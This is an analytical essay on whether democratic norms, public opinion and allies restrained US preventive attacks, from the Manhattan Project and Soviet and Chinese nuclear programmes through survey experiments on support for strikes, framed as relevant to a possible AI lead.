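The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, cost about two billion dollars and employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. President Roosevelt settled policy with a handful of advisers, chiefly Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, tried to keep everyone else from learning more than their work required. Some proposals for a secret government AI project use the Manhattan Project as a model.

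Congress paid for the project without knowing what it was for, because the War Department hid the money in larger requests for military production. In June 1943 a Senate committee investigating waste in war spending began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson told its chairman, Harry Truman, that the plant belonged to a secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry. By early 1944 the sums were becoming hard to hide, so Stimson, Marshall and Bush told three House leaders about the project in February and four senators in June. The seven agreed to get the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues.

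Congress knew too little about the project to debate whether to use the bomb, but officials still worried about how it might react later. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate the project relentlessly if it failed. The prospect of an investigation gave officials a strong reason to finish the bomb and show that it worked, and little reason to hold it back.

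Truman learned little more as vice president. Stimson mentioned the project to him on 12 April 1945, just after he took the oath as president, and he and Groves briefed Truman in detail on 25 April. The attack on Hiroshima came fifteen weeks later. When Truman took office, the weapon was nearly finished and his advisers expected to use it.

### Britain's consent

The Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943 gave Britain a formal right to object to American use of the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' atomic work, never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". On paper, this was about as strong a restraint as an ally could have, because it did not depend on the Americans needing British airfields or troops.

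On 4 July 1945, before any bomb had been tested, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the Americans that the British government consented to its use against Japan. He did so in Washington at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw the agreement. Churchill had approved this on the basis of a short note from one of his ministers, without a Cabinet discussion. British voters knew nothing about it when they voted in a general election the next day. Churchill wanted the Americans to use the bomb, so the episode cannot show whether they would have respected a British refusal.

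Roosevelt never submitted the agreement to the Senate. Some members of Congress's atomic energy committee were appalled to learn in May 1947 that a foreign government had a say over an American weapon. Congress, strengthened by publicity, used its influence to end the British veto, and in January 1948 Britain gave up the consent clause as part of a new arrangement on information and uranium.

### The scientists' objections

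Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had doubts about using the bomb. The Franck Report, completed on 11 June 1945 by a committee under the physicist James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before any attack on Japan. The committee based its argument largely on the American monopoly, which it expected to last only a few years. It feared that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would require. Franck took the report to Washington and left it at Stimson's office because Stimson was away. On 16 June four scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

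Leo Szilard, the physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to begin the project, then wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Seventy scientists in Chicago, including Szilard, signed the 17 July version. They sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August, when he passed it to Stimson's office. Truman was still in Germany for the Potsdam conference and almost certainly never read it.

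Few of the scientists wanted to renounce the bomb. In a poll of 150 of them that July, only three wanted to keep it out of the war, while 69 favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. More open debate might have changed how the United States used the bomb without preventing its use. But the secrecy rules kept dissenters from approaching voters, most legislators or the press, so they could appeal only to the officials they disagreed with.

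### Calls to attack the Soviet Union

After Hiroshima, anyone could debate what the United States should do with its temporary nuclear lead. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone 2003) traces the proposals for attacking the Soviet Union over the following decade. Within months of Japan's surrender, the intelligence committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a nuclear strike if Soviet industrial and scientific progress suggested that the Soviet Union could eventually attack the United States or defend itself against an American attack. Almost any industrial country would meet that test in time. Groves wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would prevent any country it did not fully trust from making atomic weapons by destroying its capacity to do so early on.

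The advocates of preventive war included civilians, some of whom thought it was morally justified. The writer James Burnham argued that if war was coming anyway, a sudden blow that saved lives was "morally obligatory". The philosopher Bertrand Russell believed war between great powers was inevitable and would do far less harm if it came before the Soviets had the bomb. Szilard was among the first civilians to advocate preventive war to keep the American monopoly, so his 1945 petition did not reflect a general objection to using atomic weapons first.

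Other prominent Americans found preventive war abhorrent. Stimson called it "worse than nonsense" and thought Americans would make tragically unsuitable conquerors. John Foster Dulles, later secretary of state, called it "unthinkable". William Borden, who wrote an early book on nuclear strategy, objected on less moral grounds. He considered preventive war defeatist because nobody could know which hopes might yet be fulfilled.

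It is hard to tell whether such objections restrained anyone before 1949, because the United States had too few bombs to be confident of winning. In April 1947 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that the country had no bombs ready for immediate use. The country had 13 bombs that July. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, Defense Secretary James Forrestal and the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, recommended that Truman consider a war plan, BROILER, that called for about 100 bombs. The United States had 50 bombs and 32 aircraft able to carry them.

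Even a much larger attack might have failed. In May 1949 a committee of officers advised the Joint Chiefs that atomic bombing of seventy Soviet cities would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of western Europe, so American planners had to expect that a preventive war would bring immediate disaster to their allies.

The earlier two-period example gave the leading side a 0.9 chance of winning now. If that chance is lower, peace is still worth at most 140, while a war now is worth 200 times the chance of winning, minus 10. So even for a leader who faces no political penalty, war is better only if the chance of winning is above 0.75. If Truman thought his chance was lower, he would have kept the peace whether or not Americans objected to preventive war.

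Truman also expected his lead to last. Shortly before the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date. A leader who expects a rival to rise slowly has little reason to risk a preventive war. Truman never ordered a crash programme to build an arsenal large enough for such a war, but this is weaker evidence of moral restraint than it might otherwise be. He may have rejected the idea on principle or thought there was no hurry.

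### The debate in 1950

The Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 strengthened the argument for preventive war. Between February and April 1950, Paul Nitze of the State Department and a small team drafted NSC-68, a secret statement of American strategy. Nitze then thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a study of his career. His team estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 20 atomic bombs and would have 200 by mid-1954, enough for a decisive surprise attack on the United States.

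NSC 68, drafted by Paul Nitze and his colleagues in 1950, rejected preventive war. It said that the public would probably rally behind the war, but that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just or that the government had tried every peaceful alternative. The paper concluded that the United States should fight only in response to aggression so clear that the overwhelming majority of Americans would accept war.

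This passage is probably the best documentary evidence for a moral restraint, because NSC-68 was a secret paper for other officials and did not have to please voters. But the same part of NSC-68 first objects on military grounds that an atomic attack would hurt the Soviet Union badly without forcing it to surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia. The moral and military objections were connected, because a government needs a united public for a long war, and NSC-68 predicted that this one would be long. Doubts at home might have been less of a concern if a quick victory had seemed likely.

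NSC-68 did leave room for preemption. Its authors wanted American forces ready to strike, if possible, before an imminent Soviet blow landed.

On 25 August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for the United States to wage a war of aggression for the sake of peace. The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's "five A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended Anderson (Silverstone says it fired him), and he retired at the end of the year. Matthews kept his job until the following summer, when he became ambassador to Ireland.

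Truman answered both men in a broadcast on 1 September, calling preventive war a weapon of dictators. General Omar Bradley, speaking for the military, said that the United States would not wage a preventive war even on an archenemy. George Marshall, who became secretary of defense that month, argued that the moral advantage of not attacking outweighed any military advantage of attacking.

These statements show what American officials could safely say in public. Truman had good diplomatic reasons for his, since he needed allied troops in Korea and did not want Moscow to expect an attack. Marshall's predecessor, Louis Johnson, had supported preventive war in private but was careful not to do so in public. The historian Gian Gentile finds the same caution in military planning after the Second World War, when leaders who favoured striking first were often cryptic about it because the idea offended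 an American ideal of never throwing the first blow. The norm clearly affected how officials talked. It is less clear how much it affected what they were willing to do, though people who have to be cryptic find it harder to build a coalition for war.

### Voters and allies

Opinion polls support the claim that American voters opposed preventive war. In July 1950, with American soldiers fighting in Korea, Gallup found that 15 per cent of Americans wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union and 79 per cent did not. In August 1954, Gallup asked whether the country should go to war while it still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs; 13 per cent agreed and 76 per cent disagreed.

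Americans opposed starting a war with the Soviet Union even though they felt threatened by it. From 1946 onwards, most thought the Soviet Union wanted to rule the world, and in October 1954, 64 per cent expected a major war sooner or later. Their opposition does not fit the simple logic of preventive war, under which a public that thinks war is likely should favour starting it while the terms are good.

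Gallup did not ask people for their reasons. They may have thought a first strike wrong, or feared Soviet bombs and another long war. Silverstone concedes that the polls cannot measure the moral objection separately, and that the proposed war was an extreme case because it would have killed huge numbers of civilians. The BROILER plan alone assumed seven million Soviet casualties. Americans might reject such a war and still accept a raid on a single reactor.

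By 1950 no ally had the veto over the bomb's use that Britain had held in 1945. When Truman told reporters on 30 November 1950 that the use of the bomb in Korea was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington, hoping to regain something like the promise in the Quebec Agreement. Truman seemed willing in private, but his advisers kept any such commitment out of the public statement, in which he said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Britain's influence now came from its exposure to Soviet attack, its bases and its troops in Korea.

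### Eisenhower's reasons

President Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously than Truman had. In 1953, after the Soviets tested a hydrogen bomb, he wrote to Dulles that an endless arms race might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. Like Burnham, he made a moral argument for preventive war.

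Churchill, who was prime minister again, encouraged Eisenhower by saying that if Western leaders really believed the Russians meant to destroy them, perhaps they should act before Moscow had as many bombs as Washington. By Churchill's account, Eisenhower replied that "it ought to be considered". In June 1954 Dulles warned the National Security Council that the allies might not tolerate a tougher policy for long. Eisenhower asked in response whether the United States should get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and added that he had never raised this question facetiously. The prospect of losing allies was one more reason to worry about waiting, although reluctant allies are usually a restraint.

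By August 1954 Eisenhower was telling reporters that preventive war was impossible, and by the end of the year he had approved a policy paper that rejected it. Silverstone attributes the decision to three considerations, not to a belief that preventive war is wrong. The Soviets could by then reply with nuclear weapons and kill millions of Americans. Eisenhower did not know what anyone could do with the world after winning such a war. He also thought it practically impossible for Congress to meet in secret, debate a surprise attack and vote for it.

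Eisenhower assumed that only Congress could authorise a preventive war, and that its debate would warn the enemy. This legal requirement could therefore restrain him even if most members would have voted for an attack. Roosevelt had not faced this difficulty in developing the bomb, because the country was already at war and he needed only a few congressional leaders to secure the money. The constitutional restraint would also be weaker for a president who believed he could order a limited strike on his own authority.

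### A moral norm or a lack of means

In *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), Silverstone argues that Americans of this period shared a norm against preventive war, which decisively restrained their leaders but had faded by the time of the Iraq war. In his earlier paper he is more cautious, writing that because bombs were scarce, America's moral limits were never really tested before 1949, and that Eisenhower rejected preventive war for other reasons.

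The political scientist George Quester studied the same question in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000). He considered the practical obstacles but, according to Silverstone, firmly concluded that democratic norms explain American restraint. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report the Pentagon commissioned from the University of Maryland, similarly concludes that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important of several possible explanations. Another is the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made it reasonable to wait.

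The historian Marc Trachtenberg pays more attention to military power. His article *A Wasting Asset* shows how closely American leaders followed the nuclear balance. They were cautious in the winter after the Korean War began, when they felt weak, and more willing to risk a wider war once rearmament had taken effect. Silverstone counts Trachtenberg among the scholars who think that both practical and moral objections mattered.

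The timing supports Trachtenberg's emphasis. Eisenhower began raising preventive war in private as a serious question in 1953, when the American stockpile passed a thousand weapons and the Soviets had perhaps a tenth as many, with few ways to deliver them to the United States. If a moral norm had been the main barrier, Eisenhower should have been as reluctant to discuss the idea as Truman was. The difference may have been personal, though, since Truman had nearly three hundred bombs by mid-1950 and still rejected preventive war outright.

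The strongest evidence for the norm is the secret passage in NSC-68 and Dulles's private objection that no man should "arrogate to himself" a decision to kill tens of millions. There is also good evidence from the secret meetings President Kennedy's advisers held in October 1962 about Soviet missiles in Cuba, where his brother Robert opposed a surprise air strike partly because it would resemble Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. The stockpile figures, the 1949 study of atomic bombing and the records of Eisenhower's conversations support an explanation based on feasibility. Truman's speech is weaker evidence for either side, because he would have had reason to give it whatever he believed.

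On balance, lack of means is enough to explain American restraint before 1950, and the threat of Soviet retaliation is enough after about 1954. The norm may have been decisive only in the years between, and even then Western Europe was exposed to attack by the Soviet army. The case is compatible with Schweller's claim about democracies but gives it little support. China in the early 1960s is a better test in one respect, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

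### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to reconstruct how Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, dealt with China's nuclear programme. Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the decade. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president would find a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. Bundy later dismissed these discussions as just talk, but the records show that officials asked for military plans and approached two foreign governments.

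In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs answered a Pentagon request for ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. Their list included propaganda, blockade, sabotage, conventional air attack and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, a famously aggressive commander, wrote in his covering memo that overt force was unrealistic because China might retaliate, the war might spread, and the United States would struggle to justify its action to the world. LeMay thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly backed down.

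Kennedy therefore sought help from the Soviet Union, which was quarrelling bitterly with China. Bundy raised the Chinese programme in May with the Soviet ambassador, who instead complained about a plan to give NATO allies a share in a nuclear missile force. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up that force in exchange for Soviet help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. In July Kennedy instructed his envoy Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action.

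Khrushchev's refusal to join the United States against China was the most effective foreign restraint on Kennedy. He told Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, since those who lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He could hardly have agreed in any case, because siding with the United States against another communist state would have been politically untenable.

In public Kennedy had sounded much like Truman. Bacevich's *Tailors to the Emperor* quotes his assurance of 10 June 1963 that the United States "will never start a war". Eleven days later Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary about a White House meeting on the test ban at which the possibility of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities came up. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) compares the diary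 with the State Department's published version, whose editors had deleted the passage.

Kennedy also liked the idea of a deniable attack. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, recalled him musing that it would not be too hard if "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the facilities. This suggests that Kennedy, at least while he was thinking aloud, expected people to condemn an attack and saw the norm against it as a problem he could avoid by hiding who was responsible.

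After Khrushchev's refusal, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack on the Chinese sites. The plan they finished in December 1963 needed so many flights that they also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets. That September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, had come to Washington and proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could reach the sites without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, which he thought had been based more on hope than on realism. His officials still agreed to set up a joint group to study raids.

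### The case against a strike

The most influential sceptic was Robert Johnson, an Asia specialist at the State Department. In 1963 he led a long study that concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. China could not reach the United States, and it would risk annihilation if it used a nuclear weapon first. According to the National Security Archive, the study also concluded that the bomb's direct military value to China was to deter attacks on its own territory. If the study was right, there was little shift in power for a preventive attack to stop.

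Johnson (1964), in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, examined the options for attack. He accepted that American aircraft could disable the known sites without nuclear weapons. But an attack would delay the programme by four or five years at best, after which the United States might have to attack again in worse conditions. A longer delay would mean destroying China's research facilities and probably killing its scientists, which would be harder both to do and to justify. The CIA also might not have found all the sites. If the bombers missed one and China then tested a weapon, the United States would have suffered the political damage of attacking without preventing a Chinese bomb.

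Robert Johnson expected a preventive attack on China to do serious political damage. China could present the attack as a racist attempt to keep non-white countries weak, and it might retaliate against Taiwan. American diplomats had also been telling Asian governments that a Chinese bomb would matter little, so they could not easily call it dangerous enough to justify a war.

He thought covert action was the most politically feasible option, but found little of it practical. A bombing raid with Taiwanese crews would fool nobody, since Taiwan had hardly any bombers of its own. In the earlier example, secrecy changed the decision only if the chance of exposure was below three in four, and here exposure was close to certain. Parachuting in saboteurs looked more promising. A hundred men might briefly overwhelm the guards at a site and damage key equipment before the Chinese killed them. Beijing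 might even keep quiet about the raid and make superficial repairs to leave the Americans unsure of the result. But after one such raid, China would guard its other sites much better, so several teams would have to attack at the same time.

*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*, a State Department collection of official documents, includes White House aide Robert Komer's account of a lunch of government planners on 17 September 1964. Henry Rowen of the Defense Department argued there that Robert Johnson was thinking too much about the short term. Soviet power had grown enormously in the fifteen years since the first Soviet test, he said, and China might have crude intercontinental missiles in another fifteen. Rowen wanted a limited air attack on China's two main nuclear sites, carried out openly, secretly or under cover of a wider conflict. He thought it would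 gain two to five years and might deter the Chinese from rebuilding.

Robert Johnson replied that China was much further behind than the Soviet Union had been in 1949, and that countries such as Israel would have their own reasons to build a bomb whatever happened to China's. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of planning, thought that nuclear weapons had made the Soviets more careful. He and Komer also worried about precedent: Egypt might feel free to attack Israel's nuclear facilities, and the Soviets might do something similar elsewhere. Rowen admitted that he had assumed the best case for an attack and the worst case for doing nothing.

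Komer's account does not record anyone saying that an unprovoked attack was simply wrong, though it is only a summary and someone may have said so. The political objections he recorded concerned what other people would think and do. The planners treated the norm against such an attack as a fact about the outside world that would make attacking more politically damaging. Rostow thought that they would have an overwhelming case if China attacked first in south-east Asia, much as Bethmann-Hollweg had wanted Russia to mobilise first in 1914.

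Senior officials had reached a similar position two days earlier. Bundy recorded on 15 September that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, but would look closely at striking the nuclear sites if war with China began for other reasons. Burr and Richelson add that President Johnson was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. Voters thus had some influence over a decision they knew little about. The columnist Stewart Alsop had told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1963 that Kennedy's circle had agreed in principle to stop China by whatever means necessary, but the plans remained secret. Harriman wanted serious talks with the Soviets about China right after the election, which suggests that some officials thought the electoral restraint would soon end.

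The written record may make the decision look firmer than it was. Richard Helms of the CIA told the planners at lunch that he had raised the subject at the White House several times and been told to keep his mouth shut. Komer told Bundy he suspected that several others at the lunch had concluded that some planning was probably under way. Komer suggested that if it was, or if it ought to be, the best cover might be to spread the word that the government had decided against an attack. A document rejecting preventive action could therefore be cover for planning, although in this case no attack followed.

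China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The bomb used enriched uranium, which surprised American analysts, who had expected plutonium and thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished. Lanzhou was one of the two sites on the American target list, but a raid that autumn would probably have come after the plant had produced the uranium for the first bomb.

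## Survey experiments on public support for preventive strikes

Gallup polls in the early 1950s showed that most Americans did not want to attack the Soviet Union, but not whether this was because they thought an attack wrong or because they feared Soviet bombs. Survey experiments can help separate such reasons. Researchers randomly assign people to read versions of a short crisis scenario that differ in one detail, then ask everyone the same question about whether to attack.

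Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, fear of war and every other trait, measured or not. If 50 per cent of one group support an attack and 40 per cent of the group that read the changed detail do, the change probably lowered support by about 10 points. But chance can also produce a gap. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points with 500 people in each group and about 21 points with 43. This is a problem for experiments on legislators, since few of them answer surveys.

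### Attacking a democracy or a dictatorship

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published one of the best-known of these experiments in 2013. People in the United States and Britain read about a country close to developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support military strikes against it. Some were told that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Tomz and Weeks (2025) report in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* that voters were significantly less willing to attack a democracy, and that later experiments in many other countries had the same result.

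Answers to follow-up questions suggested that regime type affected support for a strike by changing how threatening people found the country and how they judged the morality of attacking it. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomised the regime type but not these beliefs. Someone who has just opposed a strike may call it immoral to justify that answer. It also matters which belief has more influence, because a voter who opposes attacking a democracy that seems harmless might support an attack if a leader made it seem dangerous, whereas a moral objection should be harder to overcome.

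The result fits Schweller's prediction that a declining democracy will accommodate a democratic challenger. It does not help explain why a democracy would refrain from attacking a dictatorship, which is the harder part of his claim. If anything, it suggests that voters are most willing to strike an authoritarian rival's weapons programme.

Readers may also fill in details that the story leaves out. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued in 2025 that Americans who read the word "democracy" picture a mostly white country, and that race explains their reluctance to attack it. Tomz and Weeks write the argument as a sum:

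total effect of democracy = α × β + γ.

Here α is how much the word "democracy" raises the belief that the country is mostly white, β is how much that belief changes support for an attack, and γ is the word's effect on support by all other routes. Suppose the word led an extra 20 per cent of respondents to believe the country was mostly white, and that this belief lowered their support by 10 points. Race would then account for 2 points of the total effect. If either α or β is zero, race explains none of it.

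An earlier experiment by Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey gave the critics some support. When the researchers asked people to guess the country's racial make-up, those who had read about a democracy were more likely to guess that it was mostly white. But people may form such a guess only because someone asks for it. The researchers had also asked respondents to write down at least five things that came to mind about the country. Tomz and Weeks had two coders read hundreds of these entries. The coders found no mention of skin colour, and words such as "Western" or "Middle Eastern" were rare.

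Tomz and Weeks also reanalysed the critics' experiments. Respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country than a mostly white one, and they were still less willing to attack a democracy when race was taken into account. The critics' argument requires both that respondents assume democracies are mostly white and that they are more willing to attack non-white countries. Tomz and Weeks have an interest in defending their earlier finding, but they used the critics' data.

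### Silverstone's survey of 2003

*The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports a survey that Silverstone commissioned to find out whether Americans object to preventive war as such. A polling firm telephoned a national sample of 800 registered voters between 10 and 13 November 2003, about eight months after the invasion of Iraq. The first three of his six questions described preventive attacks in increasing detail. He expected many people to reject the idea in the abstract and fewer to reject it as the threat became more specific.

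| What Silverstone asked about | Against force | For force |
|---|---|---|
| A general rule against attacking states that pose no imminent threat | 76% | 18% |
| A state suspected of developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 43% | 50% |
| Iran, if suspected of developing nuclear weapons | 43% | 47% |

The question about Iran included the condition that there was no evidence the country planned to use the weapons or threaten anyone with them. Since 76 and 50 per cent add up to 126, at least 26 per cent of respondents must have endorsed the general rule and then supported an exception to it. Naming Iran did not raise support any further. With 800 respondents, the margin of error on the gap between supporters and opponents is about 7 points, so the lead for force against Iran could be due to chance, and the lead on the preceding question is of borderline significance.

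Silverstone concluded that Americans share no general norm against preventive war. The figures show that many people's objection is weak, but his survey was an ordinary poll, and the questions differed in more than specificity. On the first question, people opposed force by agreeing with a statement. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement they are given, which could have inflated the 76 per cent.

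Support also depends on the alternatives respondents are offered. In three studies in the United States and Israel, support for military action was much higher when researchers asked about it alone than when they asked people to choose between it and diplomacy, and sometimes the majority changed sides. *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* also cites a poll from before the Iraq war in which 66 per cent preferred deterrence and 25 per cent preventive war. Silverstone might have found far less than 47 per cent support for attacking Iran if he had offered deterrence as an alternative.

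Party and ideology best predicted people's answers. In the specific cases, Republicans and conservatives supported force by very large margins, Democrats and liberals opposed it by equally large margins, and independents and moderates split roughly evenly. Silverstone acknowledged that attitudes toward the leaders in office can affect such answers. In November 2003 the president was George W. Bush, a Republican who had just fought a preventive war, so Democrats who opposed force might have been objecting to him.

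This split also affects how much an attack would hurt a president politically. A president whose own party approves will not lose many votes by angering people who would have voted for the other party anyway. Opposition from 43 per cent of the public may therefore restrain him much less than one might expect, unless the opponents include his own supporters or the voters who decide close elections.

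### Approval from the United Nations and allies

There is strong evidence that multilateral approval raises public support for using force, according to *Colin Powell Fellowship*, an SMU blog post summarizing work by the political scientists Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia. They also found that support was highest for operations to protect civilians from atrocities and lowest for operations to fight insurgents. A government planning a preventive attack would thus have a reason to present it as protecting civilians.

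In an experiment with 2,205 British respondents, allies' approval of an operation and their participation in it each raised support separately. Britain's share of the whole force mattered far more than the number of British troops, and the enemy's strength affected support only when Britain was to supply a large share. Respondents seem to have cared about whether other countries shared the burden as well as whether the operation was right.

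Voters may not care much which organisation approves military action. *The Decision to Go to War*, an analysis of British polling by the defence research institute RUSI, concludes that the UN and NATO play a similar role as "legitimising stamps of endorsement". Legally they are very different, because under the UN Charter only the Security Council can authorise a preventive attack. If voters accept NATO's approval as a substitute, a leader can win much of the domestic legitimacy of a lawful war without the legal authority. This would be especially useful against Russia or China, either of which could veto a Security Council resolution.

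UN approval affects public opinion outside democracies too. In an experiment in Brazil and China, it had a larger effect in both countries than whether the target was a democracy. Once the researchers accounted for UN approval, Chinese respondents did not seem to care about the target's regime at all. Citizens of an autocracy can evidently distinguish between more and less legitimate uses of force. The difference in a democracy would then have to be that leaders need their citizens' approval more.

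It is less clear why endorsement works. Voters may value it for its own sake or treat it as a sign from better-informed governments that the attack is sensible. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020), an article on foreign policy elites, argues that if endorsement mainly conveys information, it should influence elites less than the public, because elites already know more. In either case, a government loses some secrecy because it has to ask for approval before it attacks.

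### When a norm competes with military success

Experiments on nuclear weapons ask people to choose between a moral rule and a military advantage. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about dropping a nuclear weapon on a densely populated Iranian city to avoid a costly ground invasion. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half preferred the nuclear attack and almost 60 per cent would have approved of it. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the study, took the result as a warning to anyone who expected the public to restrain President Trump.

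The warning has some merit. If most people will accept mass civilian deaths to spare their own soldiers, a moral objection to a preventive raid that kills far fewer people may not count for much. But the respondents' alternative was a ground invasion, so they were choosing between two ways of fighting. People who want to lose fewer of their own soldiers in a war may still object to starting one.

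Small changes to the scenario shift the results considerably. Among the studies that Smetana and colleagues review, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that support for saturation bombing of the Iranian city fell when they reminded people of the ethical and legal norms against targeting civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear blast similarly reduced support for nuclear use. The norm seems to affect people more when someone brings it up, so public debate before an attack could reduce support for it.

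The target also matters. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found little support among Americans, Japanese and South Koreans for nuclear strikes on North Korea, whether as first use or in retaliation. *Attitudes Toward the Use of Force*, which presented 3,000 Americans with scenarios that varied several features at once, argues that existing studies disagree about what drives these attitudes and that the way citizens weigh trade-offs over the use of force is poorly understood.

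### Does public opinion reach decision-makers?

Public opposition restrains a leader only if the leader responds to it. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested whether politicians respond to public opinion in an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. In the scenario, ten armed terrorists come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border to take hostages, wound several soldiers, and in some cases escape. The government is considering attacking their bases in Lebanon, and security officials disagree about whether to do so. Half the participants read that the public strongly supported the attack, with more than 75 per cent of voters in favour and citizens demonstrating for it. The other half read that the public opposed it just as strongly.

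Knesset members were more willing to attack when the public was in favour, by 16 points according to Smetana and colleagues. The Knesset study's supplementary information shows that the researchers found contact details for 288 current and former members, of whom 87 answered. Three-quarters of the respondents were no longer in parliament, and the left was over-represented. With so few people in each group, a simple comparison of percentages could easily be off by 15 or 20 points, so the experiment is better evidence that public opinion matters than of how much it matters.

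The researchers also asked members what would happen if a government went to war against strong public opposition, or stayed out when the public strongly wanted war. Members expected either choice to do heavy political damage. These answers are about as close as a survey comes to measuring *k*, the political penalty in the two-period example, and they support the earlier suggestion that *k* can be negative.

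Voters can also influence policy by choosing different leaders. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo asked Israelis and Americans to compare imaginary parties or candidates whose features varied at random. Security policy affected their choices as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. But voters can only influence policy this way at elections, and a short lead in AI could end before the next one.

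Other experiments on elites have found effects of similar size. Chu and Recchia told British members of parliament that the public supported military patrols in the South China Sea, which raised the members' own support by 19 points. Erik Lin-Greenberg found a 15-point difference among American military officers asked about operations in Somalia.

Between October 2024 and January 2025, Smetana and colleagues surveyed 103 British members of parliament, along with 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy roles. Participants imagined that they were national security advisers. In one scenario, Iran defies a warning and fires chemical weapons at American or British bases, killing at least 4,700 troops and 6,100 civilians. The leader can retaliate with a few nuclear missiles, which have a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, or with many conventional missiles,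 which have a moderate chance. Participants read either that 81 per cent of the public would support a nuclear response or that 81 per cent would oppose it.

| Participants | Would advise nuclear use if public opposed | Would advise nuclear use if public supportive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% | 23 points |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% | 16 points |
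| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% | 16 points |

The results for both groups of employees were clearly statistically significant, and the result for members of parliament narrowly missed the usual threshold. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not change them to fit the results. Still, a third of the American employees would have advised a nuclear strike even when four-fifths of the public opposed it. On these figures, public opposition makes an attack less likely but far from impossible.

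Participants also thought that public support would make their own leader more likely to choose nuclear weapons, but this effect was not significant among members of parliament. An official who does not care about polls may still expect the president to care about them, and may argue or look for allies accordingly.

Public opinion mattered less in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. It moved participants' advice by only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was statistically significant only among British government employees. Perhaps officials pay less attention to voters when the military stakes are higher or when retaliation already seems justified. If the higher stakes are the reason, leaders who believed that a rival's AI would soon leave them defenceless might also give less weight to public opinion.

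None of these experiments on decision-makers involves a preventive attack. The Knesset scenario and both nuclear scenarios begin with an enemy raid or attack, and the South China Sea scenario involves patrols and no attack. Public opposition might matter more in a preventive case, because the leader could not justify the strike as a response to an attack. It might matter less if the government had convinced itself that it was running out of time.

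### Limits of hypothetical questions

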